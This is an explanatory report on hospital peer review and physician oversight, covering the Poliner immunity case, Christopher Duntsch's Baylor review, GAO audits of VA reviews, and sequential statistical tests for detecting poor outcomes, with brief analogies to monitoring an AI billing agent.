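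The law also requires no notice or hearing for a restriction of up to 14 days while the hospital investigates whether to take further action. The hospital may restrict a doctor immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if waiting "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual".

The 14-day provision requires neither the doctor's consent nor a finding of danger, so it covers the situation that Presbyterian's bylaws handled badly. But it waives only the third condition, so a hospital still needs a reasonable belief and a reasonable effort to obtain the facts on the first day. The Fifth Circuit left open whether the imminent-danger provision waives the other conditions too.

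### Why the jury and the appeals court disagreed

Poliner sued in 2000. The trial judge ruled that the June suspension was immune but let a jury consider the abeyance, because Knochel's threat might have made it a summary suspension in effect. The judge also excluded the results of the 44-case review, so jurors knew about the investigation, suspension and reinstatement, but not that six cardiologists had criticised Poliner's care in more than half of the cases they reviewed.

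In August 2004 the jury unanimously awarded Poliner $366,211,159.30. He had evidence of about $10,000 in lost income, and almost all the rest was for mental anguish, injury to his career and punishment of the defendants. American Medical News (2004) reported that Knochel's share was $141 million. Two other doctors settled. The judge then reduced the damages, and the final judgment against Knochel and the hospital came to about $33 million with interest.

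The trial judge and the appeals court drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

| Condition | Evidence that the trial judge thought supported the jury | The Fifth Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the action furthers quality care | Knochel didn't know whether Poliner was a present danger | The missed artery and the earlier cases gave ample reason for concern |
| Effort to obtain the facts | The defendants would not discuss the cases with Poliner before restricting him | Colleagues had reviewed the earlier cases, and Knochel spoke to four doctors about Patient 36, two of whom had spoken with Poliner |
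| Notice and hearing | Poliner had no hearing and no chance to consult a lawyer | The first restriction needed no hearing, and Poliner had notice and a lawyer before the extension |
| Belief that the facts warrant the action | Knochel was prepared to suspend Poliner without knowing whether he was dangerous | The restriction was temporary, matched the concern and left his other privileges alone |

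Knochel's admission mattered much less on appeal because the Fifth Circuit applied the Act rather than the hospital's bylaws. The bylaws allowed summary suspension only when there was a present danger, but a hospital can break its own bylaws and still be immune from damages under the Act.

The court also applied the 14-day limit flexibly. Poliner pointed out that the first abeyance had lasted 15 days. The court replied that the committee had decided on the extension within 14 days, even though Poliner signed it later. It then held that the extension responded to possible imminent danger, given the 44-case review and the error with Patient 36. Poliner argued that this exception was for doctors who suddenly become impaired or grossly incompetent, but the court found no such limit in the text.

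The evidence of urgency on 14 May was the weakest part of the hospital's case. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes the argument that three of the four cases in the abeyance letter were months old and so could not have posed an immediate danger. But the 14-day provision required only a reasonable basis to investigate and restrict, and a serious new error after three recent concerns provides one.

### Judging a decision by what was known

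At trial, Poliner's experts defended his treatment, and he argued that following his critics' advice would have endangered his patients. The Fifth Circuit held that this could not defeat immunity even if true. The reviewers did not have those expert opinions in 1998, and the Act requires their beliefs to be reasonable, not correct. Immunity would be a "hollow shield" if a doctor could defeat it by finding experts years later who disagreed with the reviewers.

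An example supports the court's view. Suppose ten doctors have records like Poliner's on 14 May, and three of them are dangerous. A chair who restricts all ten for two weeks will be wrong about seven. The decision could still be reasonable if two weeks of lost work for those seven does less harm than the other three would do in the same time. The argument weakens as the restriction continues, because the harm to the seven grows and the chair has had time to learn more. The Act normally requires fair procedures once 14 days have passed, which roughly fits this reasoning.

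The same reasoning appears in the case of another Texas cardiologist, Dr. Patel, described in *Health Law* (2004). He later produced evidence to rebut the reports behind his suspension, but a federal district court agreed with the hospital that its original decision had been reasonable.

How much evidence a hospital needs at the start is less clear. Higginbotham cites a Wisconsin case in which one slipped surgical instrument, which left a patient quadriplegic for a time, was enough for a temporary suspension. In *Brown v. Presbyterian Healthcare*, an appeals court found that reading two charts was not a reasonable effort before revoking a doctor's obstetric privileges. These cases suggest a lower standard for temporary measures than for permanent ones, but courts have not been consistent. Ho describes a Nevada case in which a hospital kept its immunity after dismissing a physician with a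 good record because of a single death.

A short suspension of gallbladder privileges for the surgeon whose patient had a bile duct injury would probably be easy to defend if someone had first examined the case. Suspending her hernia privilege as well would be harder to justify, since the Fifth Circuit gave weight to how narrow Poliner's restriction was.

### Recent decisions

The Supreme Court declined to hear Poliner's appeal in 2009, according to the docket on CertPool. Hospitals have continued to win similar cases. In *Weiner v. St. Peter's Health* (McKinnon, 2025), the Montana Supreme Court held that a hospital was immune from damages in a suit by an oncologist, Thomas Weiner. Like the Fifth Circuit, the court assessed the hospital's decisions separately. Hall Render's *Montana Supreme Court Affirms HCQIA Immunity for Hospital Peer Review* (2025) lists four, including the start of Weiner's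 summary suspension and its extension. A hospital therefore can't rely on a good reason for the first restriction to justify every later one.

A doctor still has some legal options when a hospital is immune from damages. Casemine describes a case in which a lower court dismissed a Dr. Khamamkar's whole lawsuit on grounds of immunity. The Nevada Supreme Court revived it, partly because the Act does not prevent a judge from declaring that a hospital acted unlawfully. Such a declaration may help repair a doctor's reputation. But an order against the hospital would be of little use in a case like Poliner's abeyance, because a restriction of a few weeks could easily end before a judge ruled on it.

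A doctor may also find it hard to remove a suspension from the record after it ends. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Tennessee Upholds HHS' Refusal to Void Data Bank Report* (2025) reports on a physician whose hospital had lifted his summary suspension. The court held that the report could stay in the NPDB because the hospital had ended the suspension without vacating, or cancelling, the original decision. *Texas Panel Says Doc Can't Block Report Of Suspension* (Kang, 2026) describes a San Antonio physician who tried to stop his hospital from reporting his suspension. He lost because he had not shown that the hospital specifically intended to harm him, which state law required him to show.

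### Sham peer review

Critics use "sham peer review" to mean a review started for an improper reason, such as removing a competitor or punishing a whistleblower. Poliner said his solo practice threatened the hospital's dominant cardiology groups. The Fifth Circuit seriously doubted that he had proved this, and held that motive was irrelevant to immunity. A rival who acts out of malice can therefore be immune if the evidence would have led a reasonable reviewer to do the same.

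The ban on competitors offers partial protection because it applies only to the people who decide a hearing under the Act's model procedure. Benson and colleagues note that rivals may still be able to testify or present the hospital's case.

Ho gives the example of Thomas Wieters, a South Carolina surgeon who complained about medication errors and poor monitoring. His hospital called him disruptive and summarily suspended him, although a committee of surgeons had found no problems with his care. State inspectors later found serious threats to patient safety at the hospital. Wieters lost his lawsuit because the hospital was immune, and a court ordered him to pay $357,000 towards its legal fees. The Act allows such orders if a doctor's claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

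Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Hospitalist attributes the lack of data to the secrecy of the reviews. Surveys mostly measure fear and general impressions. Becker's Hospital Review's *More than half of physicians fear peer review misuse, survey finds* reports that 56% of physicians were highly concerned about misuse. Yet in a 2024 survey of 1,023 physicians, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *How physicians feel about peer reviews*, 79% had never undergone a review, so much of the concern probably comes from other people's experiences. When the American College of Surgeons (2021) asked its governors whether physicians under investigation received due process, 76% answered usually or always, and 12% answered seldom or never. The 12% does not measure sham reviews, because a review can be unfair without being malicious, and malicious reviews can follow every rule.

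Physicians rarely overcome immunity in court. Benson and colleagues cite a lawyer's count of 133 challenges by 2011, of which 17 (about 13%) succeeded. The low rate could mean that most hospitals act reasonably, or that the presumption in their favour is too hard to rebut. The count omits doctors who settled, gave up or never sued.

Some whistleblowers do win. The Nevada Supreme Court denied immunity to a hospital that had dismissed Kenneth Clark, a rehabilitation physician, after he complained to outside bodies about substandard care. In San Francisco, a jury awarded $4.3 million to a Dr. Ulrich, who had resigned while under review after criticising layoffs at his hospital. He sued over free speech and due process, and the Act gives no immunity from civil rights claims.

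### Would reviewers act without protection?

Defenders of immunity reply that few doctors would restrict a colleague if they might have to pay damages for it. Knochel's share of the verdict, $141 million, showed how much a jury could award against one doctor. The president of the Dallas County Medical Society told American Medical News that the case put "a very real question mark on our ability to police ourselves". Higginbotham accepted that immunity would sometimes be harsh on individual doctors, but thought Congress had chosen to allow that in order to protect patients from incompetent ones.

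Without immunity, a reviewer would also face more legal risk from restricting a doctor than from leaving the doctor alone, because a restricted doctor has a strong reason to sue. Injured patients might sue a hospital for failing to act, but Benson and colleagues found that appellate courts in Tennessee and Colorado had blocked claims that hospitals were negligent in granting privileges.

This is a good argument for some protection, but there is less evidence that immunity makes hospitals act. Before the Act, Congress heard testimony that fear of lawsuits discouraged reviews, and hospitals often let doctors resign quietly. But Benson and colleagues cite a study of state laws that found only a strong penalty for failing to report disciplinary actions affected how many hospitals reported. Reports are an imperfect measure of reviews, since a hospital may act without reporting, but the finding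 suggests that reviewers may need a reason to act as well as protection when they do.

Gruessner objects that supporters of immunity accept false accusations against good physicians because they assume that ignoring a bad one is worse. That assumption seems reasonable for a two-week restriction, but it is less convincing for a five-month suspension or a report that stays on a doctor's record.

Benson and colleagues would abolish all the statutory protections and make reviews public. A more modest change would be to use more reviewers from outside the hospital, who are less likely to be rivals or friends of the doctor. Outside reviews are now rare. In a survey Benson and colleagues cite, they made up less than 1% of reviews at 87% of hospitals.

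Reviewers who are friendly to a doctor can be as dangerous as hostile ones. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart specialists arranged large numbers of unnecessary operations between 1992 and 2002, and some patients died. Other doctors warned about the operations, but the two specialists and the hospital's administrators blocked any review.

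## Christopher Duntsch and the Veterans Affairs hospitals: reviews that failed to protect patients

Doctors at Baylor Regional Medical Center of Plano, near Dallas, let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operate again before they had finished reviewing him. His next patient bled to death. He then injured patients at three other facilities before Texas suspended his licence in June 2013. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly patient, and he received a life sentence.

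The fullest sworn account of Duntsch's case is the testimony from his trial, which Lang (2018) summarised in *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas* when an appeals court upheld the conviction. The case was extreme. ProPublica's *Dr. Death* reports that 33 of his 37 patients over about two years were injured during or after surgery. Audits of VA hospitals are better evidence of how more ordinary reviews go wrong.

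### Three injured patients in five weeks

Duntsch began operating at Baylor in 2011. On 30 December he performed back surgery on a patient named Passmore, assisted by the vascular surgeon Mark Hoyle. Hoyle testified that he physically stopped the operation because Duntsch was working next to the spinal cord and couldn't see through the blood. Hoyle told Duntsch that he was dangerous and cancelled three other operations they had scheduled together. On 11 January 2012 another vascular surgeon, Randall Kirby, watched Duntsch struggle with what Kirby considered about the easiest operation in spine surgery. Both patients have lasting nerve damage.

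On 2 February Duntsch operated on the neck of Jerry Summers, a friend since school. Summers lost 1,900 cc of blood, roughly ten times the usual amount, and woke up unable to move his arms or legs.

Hoyle and Kirby had each seen enough to alarm them, but in the testimony of Joseph Sample, who chaired Baylor's peer review committee, the committee's involvement begins with the Summers case. Hoyle's refusal to work with Duntsch again did not protect patients whom Duntsch operated on with other surgeons assisting. A policy like AdventHealth Hendersonville's, which allows a focused review after a single untoward event, would have let Baylor start one after either of the earlier operations if someone had reported it.

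The report that did reach the committee was partly false. An intensive care nurse passed on Summers's statement that he and Duntsch had taken cocaine and heroin together. According to ProPublica, Summers later admitted making up a story about a cocaine binge because he felt abandoned. The committee sent Duntsch for a drug evaluation and asked him not to schedule any operations for two weeks.

Sample testified that the committee was also worried about the surgery itself, because its members felt that Duntsch had failed to recognise the complications and might have performed an inadequate second operation on Summers. The negative drug test removed one explanation for the injury but did not assess his technique. An external review of the operation was still under way.

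### A return before the review was complete

About three weeks later, Duntsch asked to operate again. The committee agreed without waiting for the external review, but asked him to schedule only minor procedures, and he accepted. His next operation, on 12 March, was on Kellie Martin, a 55-year-old schoolteacher. One of his instruments cut a major blood vessel, and she died within hours.

Martin's operation may well have complied with Baylor's limit to simple cases. Martin Lazar, a neurosurgeon who reviewed the case, called it the most common spine operation and put its death rate below one in 10,000. Such a limit makes sense for a surgeon who lacks experience with difficult cases, but it left Duntsch free to do the kind of work in which he was already hurting people. Even the defence's expert accepted that his operations on Passmore, Summers and the others described at trial were low-risk.

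Duntsch also had to enforce the limit himself, since he chose which operations to schedule. This was like telling the billing agent to issue only small refunds while leaving it able to issue refunds of any size.

Kirby gave a different account in the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013), saying that Baylor suspended Duntsch for 30 days and then required supervision at every operation, but didn't enforce the requirement. Sample's account is probably more reliable because he chaired the committee and testified under oath. If Kirby was right, though, Baylor chose a much stronger safeguard than the one Sample described.

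After Martin's death, Baylor's executive committee found Duntsch at fault in both cases and recommended reporting them to the Texas Medical Board. Duntsch took a second leave of absence. About a month after the death, he asked for his surgical privileges back, and Baylor told him he would not operate there again. He resigned on 20 April.

### The letter and the next hospital

Duntsch left with a letter that, according to ProPublica, a lawyer had negotiated. In it, Baylor stated that there had been "no summary or administrative restrictions or suspension" of his privileges. The statement was defensible in a narrow sense because the restrictions were informal. The committee had asked him to stop operating, then to keep to minor procedures, and he had agreed both times. Baylor could therefore limit his work and later deny that it had restricted him. It did not report him to the NPDB or the medical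 board, despite its own committee's recommendation.

Duntsch said he used the letter to obtain privileges at two Dallas hospitals, according to the Dallas Morning News article *Plano’s Baylor hospital faces hard questions after claims against former neurosurgeon*. Raji Kumar, chief executive of Dallas Medical Center, testified that the hospital granted him temporary privileges around 20 July because Baylor had given him "a clean slate". Dallas Medical Center had not finished checking his references.

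Duntsch's first patient there went home after several days. On 24 July he operated on Floella Brown's neck. At 6:30 the next morning, staff told him that Brown was unresponsive. At 7:44 he began an elective operation on Mary Efurd, whose earlier surgery at Baylor had gone well. Brown died, and Efurd woke in severe pain and could not move her legs. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who repaired the damage, found that Duntsch had amputated a nerve root and left an implant in muscle beside the spine.

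Robert Ippolito, the chief of surgery, testified that the hospital revoked Duntsch's privileges on 27 July, but ProPublica reports that the hospital let him resign and did not notify the NPDB. On 31 August, five weeks after the operations on Brown and Efurd, Baylor answered a request from Dallas Medical Center more frankly, writing that Duntsch's care of Summers and Martin had fallen below standard.

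Dallas Medical Center's mistake was to let Duntsch operate before it had completed his background check. Henderson told the Texas Observer that the hospital had planned a trial of five operations. Five operations can be enough to expose a surgeon this bad, and here three were enough. But the trial did not protect the patients he operated on during it.

Methodist Hospital in McKinney did find the problem that summer and refused Duntsch privileges because of "substandard or inadequate care" at Baylor. But its report to the NPDB is dated 15 January 2013, about six months after the refusal, so any hospital that checked the data bank in between would not have seen the refusal.

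### The medical board's delay

Doctors began complaining to the Texas Medical Board in the summer of 2012. The board suspended Duntsch's licence on 26 June 2013, eleven months after the operations on Brown and Efurd. During that time he cut the vocal cords and an artery of a patient at an outpatient surgery centre. At another hospital, University General, he cut a hole in Jeff Glidewell's oesophagus and sewed a sponge into the wound.

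The board received 6,000 to 8,000 complaints a year and took an average of nine months to resolve them, according to the Texas Observer. Staff had 45 days to decide whether to pursue a complaint. If they did, they subpoenaed hospital records and found two volunteer doctors from the same specialty to review the case. The investigation was confidential, and the doctor under review could keep practising throughout.

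Since 2003 the board had also been able to suspend a doctor without a hearing if he posed a continuing threat to the public. Board staff understood this to require proof of a pattern, not just one terrible operation. Irvin Zeitler, who headed the board, told ProPublica that complications are not uncommon in neurosurgery. Board members also found it highly improbable that a newly trained surgeon could be so unskilled. When Henderson pleaded for faster action, the lead investigator replied that she wished the board could suspend Duntsch during the investigation, but that its lawyers would not agree.

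By the end of August 2012 there was arguably a pattern, but the evidence was split between two hospitals. Baylor had findings against Duntsch in the cases of Summers and Martin, and Dallas Medical Center had the cases of Brown and Efurd. Allan Shulkin, who was on the board at the time, believes it would have suspended Duntsch within days if Baylor had reported him. He is judging with hindsight, but four cases would have been much harder to dismiss as bad luck than two.

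In May 2013, four months after Methodist reported Duntsch to the NPDB, University General was celebrating him as its new specialist. Kirby said that when he called to object, the owner told him Duntsch had privileges only for minimally invasive surgery. Baylor had similarly restricted Duntsch to minor procedures, and Kirby pointed out that Martin had died in a minimally invasive operation. University General also had a financial reason to take the risk, since the average neurosurgeon brings in $2.4 million a year, according to an industry estimate cited by ProPublica.

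### The 30-day rule

The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) exists partly to stop doctors from hiding their records by moving. Congress authorized it in the 1986 Act that also gave reviewers immunity, and it opened in 1990. Hospitals must check it when a clinician applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, but patients can't see it.

A hospital must report a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) if it restricts the doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, or if the doctor resigns during an investigation or in return for the hospital not investigating. For NPDB purposes, an investigation runs from the start of an inquiry until a final decision on the clinician's privileges, according to *VA Health Care* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

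Commentators disagree about whether Baylor broke these rules. ProPublica concludes that Baylor did not have to report Duntsch, because his leave lasted less than 31 days and his departure was technically voluntary. The medical blog Skeptical Scalpel (2013) argues that Baylor had to report his resignation because he was under restriction or investigation at the time.

The case for a report seems stronger. If Baylor's refusal to reinstate Duntsch was final, it barred him from operating indefinitely. If it was not final, he probably resigned during an investigation. The dates also support a report. Duntsch resigned 39 days after Martin's death, so if his second leave began within a week of the death, it lasted more than 30 days. Baylor could reply that both leaves were voluntary and that it had closed its investigation. Texas health authorities fined the hospital $100,000 in December 2014 after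 investigating its failure to report, then withdrew the fine a year later without explanation.

The 30-day threshold lets a hospital act on an early suspicion without reporting a doctor who may turn out to be competent. If hospitals had to report every restriction from the first day, they might hesitate to impose any. But a thorough review seldom fits into 30 days. GAO's later audit, *Veterans Health Care* (2026), found that VA hospitals completed only two of 23 reviews within 30 days of a summary suspension. A hospital that wants to avoid a report therefore has reason to restore the doctor's privileges before it knows whether the doctor is competent, or to keep the restriction informal, and Baylor did both.

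The doctor usually wants the same thing, because it keeps his record clean. The hospital avoids a dispute, and patients at the next hospital bear the risk. Kay Van Wey, a lawyer who represented 14 of Duntsch's patients, told ProPublica that hospitals fear lawsuits from doctors who can't find work after a report. The 1986 Act would probably have protected Baylor from paying damages, as it had protected another Dallas hospital in Lawrence Poliner's suit four years earlier, but defending a suit is expensive even for a hospital that wins. Hospitals had less to fear from patients, who had to prove under Texas law that a hospital had acted with malice in granting a doctor privileges.

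The consumer group Public Citizen found that, as of 2009, about half of US hospitals had never reported a doctor to the NPDB. It seems unlikely that half of all hospitals went almost two decades without one reportable restriction or resignation, though some small hospitals may have had nobody to report.

### Proctors who watch and proctors who can stop an operation

Proctoring creates a similar incentive, because it counts as a restriction only when the surgeon can't proceed without the proctor. A hospital can therefore avoid a report by making the proctor's attendance optional.

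A limit measured in days also fits poorly with proctoring measured in operations. Suppose the surgeon with the bile duct injury needs a proctor's approval for her next ten gallbladder removals. If she performs ten a week, she will finish long before the 30 days are up. If she performs two a month, the requirement will last five months and the hospital may have to report her, even though its concern about her is no greater.

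Efurd's operation shows why the proctor's authority matters to patients. A nurse, a surgical assistant, an equipment representative and an X-ray technician testified that people in the room had told Duntsch his hardware was in the wrong place. He answered that he could see where it was. He might also have ignored a proctor without the power to intervene, although a fellow surgeon's opinion could have carried more weight. In Passmore's operation, Hoyle stopped Duntsch by physically intervening. A proctor whose approval Duntsch needed before placing each screw would have protected Efurd much better, but a hospital has to report that kind of proctoring if it lasts too long.

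### 148 clinicians at five VA hospitals

Duntsch's case is poor evidence of how often reviews fail, because few surgeons injure so many patients so quickly. GAO's 2017 audit covered more typical concerns, from inadequate notes to unsafe practice, at five VA medical centres chosen for their differing locations and complexity. Auditors read committee minutes and interviewed officials to identify every physician and dentist whose care had required review between October 2013 and March 2017 after a concern was raised, and found 148. The five centres were not a representative sample of the VA's 170, so the results can't be used to estimate a national rate.

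The hospitals couldn't document the reviews of 67 of these 148 clinicians (45%). Most of the gaps involved focused reviews for cause, which the hospitals had required for 112 clinicians. Officials had no records for 26 of them and confirmed that another 21 reviews never took place. Records were also missing for eight of 27 clinicians whose past care the hospitals said they had reviewed, and for 12 clinicians at one centre who had met its trigger for review.

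Reviews of 16 clinicians, about 11%, started more than three months late. At one centre, department chiefs were not told to review 14 of these clinicians until 4 to 13 months after the clinicians had met the trigger. In the meantime, three of the 14 had at least one more case that most experienced colleagues would have handled differently. The other two clinicians were not reviewed for about three and a half years, until GAO asked to see their records. Their reviews found no further concerns, but nobody could have known that while the reviews were delayed.

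The hospitals should have reported nine clinicians to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). They had restricted or revoked the privileges of five, and the other four had resigned or retired while under review. The hospitals reported only one to the NPDB, 136 days after internal appeals ended, although VA policy allowed 15 days. They reported none of the nine to state licensing boards. One hospital also dismissed four contractors over their clinical performance and reported none of them. One of the four, whose dismissal related to patient abuse, later held privileges at another VA hospital.

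Much of this came from confusion. Officials at one hospital failed to report six clinicians because they didn't know that reporting was their job. Staff at two hospitals wrongly believed that the VA could not report contractors. But in one case that looked more like Baylor's, a director agreed to let a clinician resign, although the hospital's committee had recommended revocation, and did not report the departure. Two years later, a private hospital in the same city revoked the clinician's privileges for the same reason. Better training might have prevented the first two errors, but it would do less to prevent such an agreement.

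Even a hospital that followed VA guidance would not have reported a clinician for resigning during a focused review for cause, because the guidance, like the Palo Alto bylaws, did not count such a review as an investigation. Focused reviews for cause were the most common type of review in the audit.

### The 2026 audit

A VA official told a House hearing in 2017 that the department accepted GAO's findings and was already making reforms (Philpott, 2017, *VA Health Leaders Failed to Protect Patients from Inept Doctors*). In December 2019 the VA required hospitals to use a tool for tracking reviews and reports, and introduced annual self-assessments with regional audits. It revised its privileging policy in 2023. GAO now lists all four of its 2017 recommendations as implemented.

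GAO then returned to the subject with another five hospitals' worth of records, covering 104 clinicians. Some results were much better.

| | 2017 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | October 2013 to March 2017 | January 2020 to July 2024 |
| Focused reviews for cause with no records | 26 of 91, plus 21 that never took place | 4 of 71 |
| Reviews of past care with no records | 8 of 27 | 7 of 33 |
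| Reports to the NPDB | 1 of the 9 clinicians whom hospitals should have reported | 8 clinicians reported |
| Reports to state boards that took more than 100 days | 2 of 2 | 18 of 28, with 5 more impossible to time |

The fall in missing records for focused reviews, from 29% to 6%, is large enough to suggest real improvement, but it may exaggerate the change. The 2026 audit looked for clinicians who had undergone a review or been the subject of a report, so it would more easily have missed reviews that a committee ordered but nobody carried out. Neither group of hospitals was representative, and the 2017 figures are for clinicians, while the 2026 figures are for reviews.

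One hospital suspended all of a clinician's privileges over concerns about patient welfare, then let the clinician keep treating patients. Another responded to a clinical concern with an administrative suspension, which is meant for matters such as extended leave. That clinician resigned during the investigation, and because the hospital had used the wrong kind of suspension, it never began the process for reporting the resignation to the NPDB.

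GAO found that hospitals had not started the process of deciding whether to report seven clinicians. On exit forms for two of them, the hospitals had written that reporting to the state board should begin immediately. None of the five hospitals could give auditors a complete and accurate list of the clinicians it had reviewed or reported, and committee minutes included 16 who were missing from the lists.

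Long restrictions also caused problems. Of 36 summary suspensions, 25 lasted more than 30 days. Hospitals struggled to find outside specialists with time to review a colleague's work, partly because reviewing did not count towards their productivity targets. A competent clinician could therefore spend months unable to practise, and patients could wait longer for care.

The tracking tool could record when a review began and ended, but could not confirm that the hospital had completed the documents and stored them correctly. The annual audits used random samples that might not include anyone under review. In 2022, Congress required training on quality reviews, but by March 2026 the VA had produced courses only on credentialing and the review of new privileges.

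GAO made seven more recommendations, and the VA agreed with them fully or in principle. The VA promised the missing training by May 2027. It expected to decide by December 2026, more than two years after the audited period ended, whether hospitals should report the seven clinicians.

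## Bristol, Shipman and Lucia de Berk: outcome statistics as grounds for suspicion

A hospital that counts deaths and complications may have grounds to suspect a clinician before any colleague complains. In England, such counts could have drawn attention to failing heart surgery on babies in Bristol and murders by the general practitioner Harold Shipman, perhaps years before anyone stopped them. But in the Netherlands, a miscalculation of the probability of a coincidence helped convict an innocent nurse, Lucia de Berk, who was sentenced to life in prison.

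### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Babies died at a high rate after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and early 1990s. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, noticed the deaths and by 1991 was raising them with senior people. They largely ignored him until 1995, when a child, Joshua Loveday, died during a complex operation that Bolsin had advised against. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, a public inquiry then spent almost three years examining children's heart surgery at the hospital between 1984 and 1995. It criticised staff shortages, weak leadership, secrecy about doctors' results and managers' failure to monitor them.

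Shipman murdered patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998, and may have killed 250. Other doctors noticed how many of his patients were dying, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues write in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012) that the authorities caught him only because he had forged a will badly. Investigators then found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and altered their records to make them look ill. In 2000 a court convicted him of 15 murders.

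Poor surgery at Bristol and murder by Shipman both raised the number of deaths, so a count of deaths could only have given grounds to investigate, not distinguished the two cases.

### A test that runs after every case

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examines when a routine statistical check would have raised an alarm, using the records from Bristol and from Shipman's practice. The test updates a clinician's running score after each new result, so nobody has to wait for an annual report or decide beforehand how many cases to collect.

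The score compares two explanations of the clinician's results. Under the first, patients die or suffer complications as often as expected. Under the second, the odds of such a failure are *R* times higher. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98.) If the expected probability of failure in a case is *p*, multiplying the odds by *R* raises it to *Rp*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*). The score for each case is the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome was under the second explanation than under the first:

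- a failure adds ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*));
- a success subtracts ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*).

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the same scores and call *R* = 2 a common choice. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln((1 − *b*)/*a*), where *a* is the chance of flagging a clinician whose true odds of failure are as expected and *b* is the chance of missing one whose true odds are *R* times higher. The test ends in the clinician's favour if the total falls to ln(*b*/(1 − *a*)).

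Suppose the surgeon whose patient suffered the bile duct injury performs operations that normally go wrong 2% of the time, and the hospital wants to know whether her odds of failure have doubled. It accepts a 1% chance of concluding that they have doubled when they haven't, and a 1% chance of missing a real doubling.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure adds | ln(2/1.02) | 0.673 |
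| Each success subtracts | ln(1.02) | 0.020 |
| The alarm sounds at | ln(0.99/0.01) | 4.60 |
| Her failure rate if the odds have doubled | 0.04/1.02 | 3.9% |
| Average gain per case at that rate | 0.0392 × 0.673 − 0.9608 × 0.0198 | 0.0074 |
| Average number of cases before the test ends | 0.98 × 4.60/0.0074 | About 610 |

The 0.98 in the last row allows for the 1% of tests that wrongly end at the lower limit. The calculation is a standard approximation. It ignores how far the final case carries the score past the limit, so the true average is slightly higher.

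One failure cancels 34 successes. Starting from zero, seven failures in a row would set off the alarm, but a surgeon whose odds of failure have doubled would rarely fail that often in a row. At 150 operations a year, she would reach 610 cases after about four years, and roughly 24 of them would have gone wrong instead of the normal 12. An AI agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day would reach 610 tasks in under two hours.

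The test detects worse performance sooner. If 10% of the surgeon's operations went wrong, it would take about 93 cases, or a little over seven months. Christopher Duntsch, who injured 33 of his 37 patients, would have triggered it after about eight operations if the normal injury rate were 2%.

A hospital could also lower the limit that triggers the alarm. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, uses limits of 4.6 for 1% error rates and 2.9 for 5%. With the lower limit, the hospital would flag the surgeon after an average of about 360 cases instead of 610, more than a year and a half sooner. But it would also wrongly flag five times as many satisfactory surgeons.

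### How early the alarm would have come

At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, while the surgery was still going on. Bolsin was already complaining by then, so the alarm might have helped more by supporting his warnings than by revealing the problem sooner. It seems nobody could have run the test much earlier, because a hospital can't tell that too many babies are dying until it knows how many deaths to expect, and that requires figures from other hospitals, like those in the register.

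The test would have flagged Shipman in either 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or 1997, one year before it, depending on the source of the data and the doctors with whom Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared him. The choice of comparison therefore mattered far more than any refinement of the test. The team also ran the test on a group of London heart surgeons and found no significant departure from the expected results.

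The team ran the test in hindsight, already knowing that something had gone badly wrong at Bristol and in Shipman's practice. A fairer trial would use mostly ordinary hospitals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran the test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts and compared its alarms with the state's annual reports. Across 83 yearly results for individual hospitals, the test flagged six as having too many deaths, similar to the five in the state reports. The state may have misclassified some results, however.

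### What the test assumes

The calculation depends on *p* being right for each patient. If the surgeon operates on a frail man with a 20% risk, his death should add only 0.511 to her score, and his survival should subtract 0.182, about nine times as much as a survival at 2% risk. Hospitals estimate these risks with a statistical model that uses facts such as age and sex, but the model can omit important ones. If a surgeon's patients have a 4% risk and the hospital assumes 2%, she would look almost exactly like a surgeon who had doubled the risk for patients who really were at 2%.

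When researchers piloted monitoring of English general practitioners after Shipman, with only crude risk adjustment, many doctors appeared to have elevated death rates among their patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that the explanation was blameless behaviour, such as looking after elderly patients in care homes.

The test also assumes that cases are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That is reasonable for most operations, though a contaminated batch of instruments could harm several patients in a week. It is a much worse assumption for the billing agent, because one malformed record could cause seven wrong refunds, which is enough to set off the alarm. Ten thousand tasks a day may therefore provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent tasks would. The two-hour figure also assumes that someone learns immediately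 whether each task succeeded, but a patient might not dispute a bill for weeks.

Good results can also hide later bad ones. If a surgeon has operated well for years, the running total may be so far below the alarm level that it takes a long time to climb back. Steiner and Woodall recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum), which uses the same scores but has a total that cannot fall below zero. They simulated surgeons with a normal death rate of 10% who then lost six patients in a row. Immediately afterwards, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation, while a popular chart in which good results build up as credit was over its limit in only 32%.

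But a CUSUM has no lower limit at which it clears the clinician, so it will eventually flag every clinician. In one of Steiner and Woodall's examples, an ordinary surgeon with a 5% death rate sets off a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients, or once in almost nine years at 150 operations a year. An agent with the same failure rate and 10,000 tasks a day would set one off about every three hours. An operator who wants the speed of a CUSUM must therefore set a much higher alarm limit or have someone available to check several false alarms a day.

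### Alarms in English hospitals

England has used such charts nationally since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* traces one programme, run by Imperial College London, to analyses that the Bristol inquiry commissioned in 1999. The programme monitors deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at each trust, the type of organisation that runs NHS hospitals. Its alarms concern trusts rather than individual doctors, but they are the best evidence of what investigators find when they follow up an alarm.

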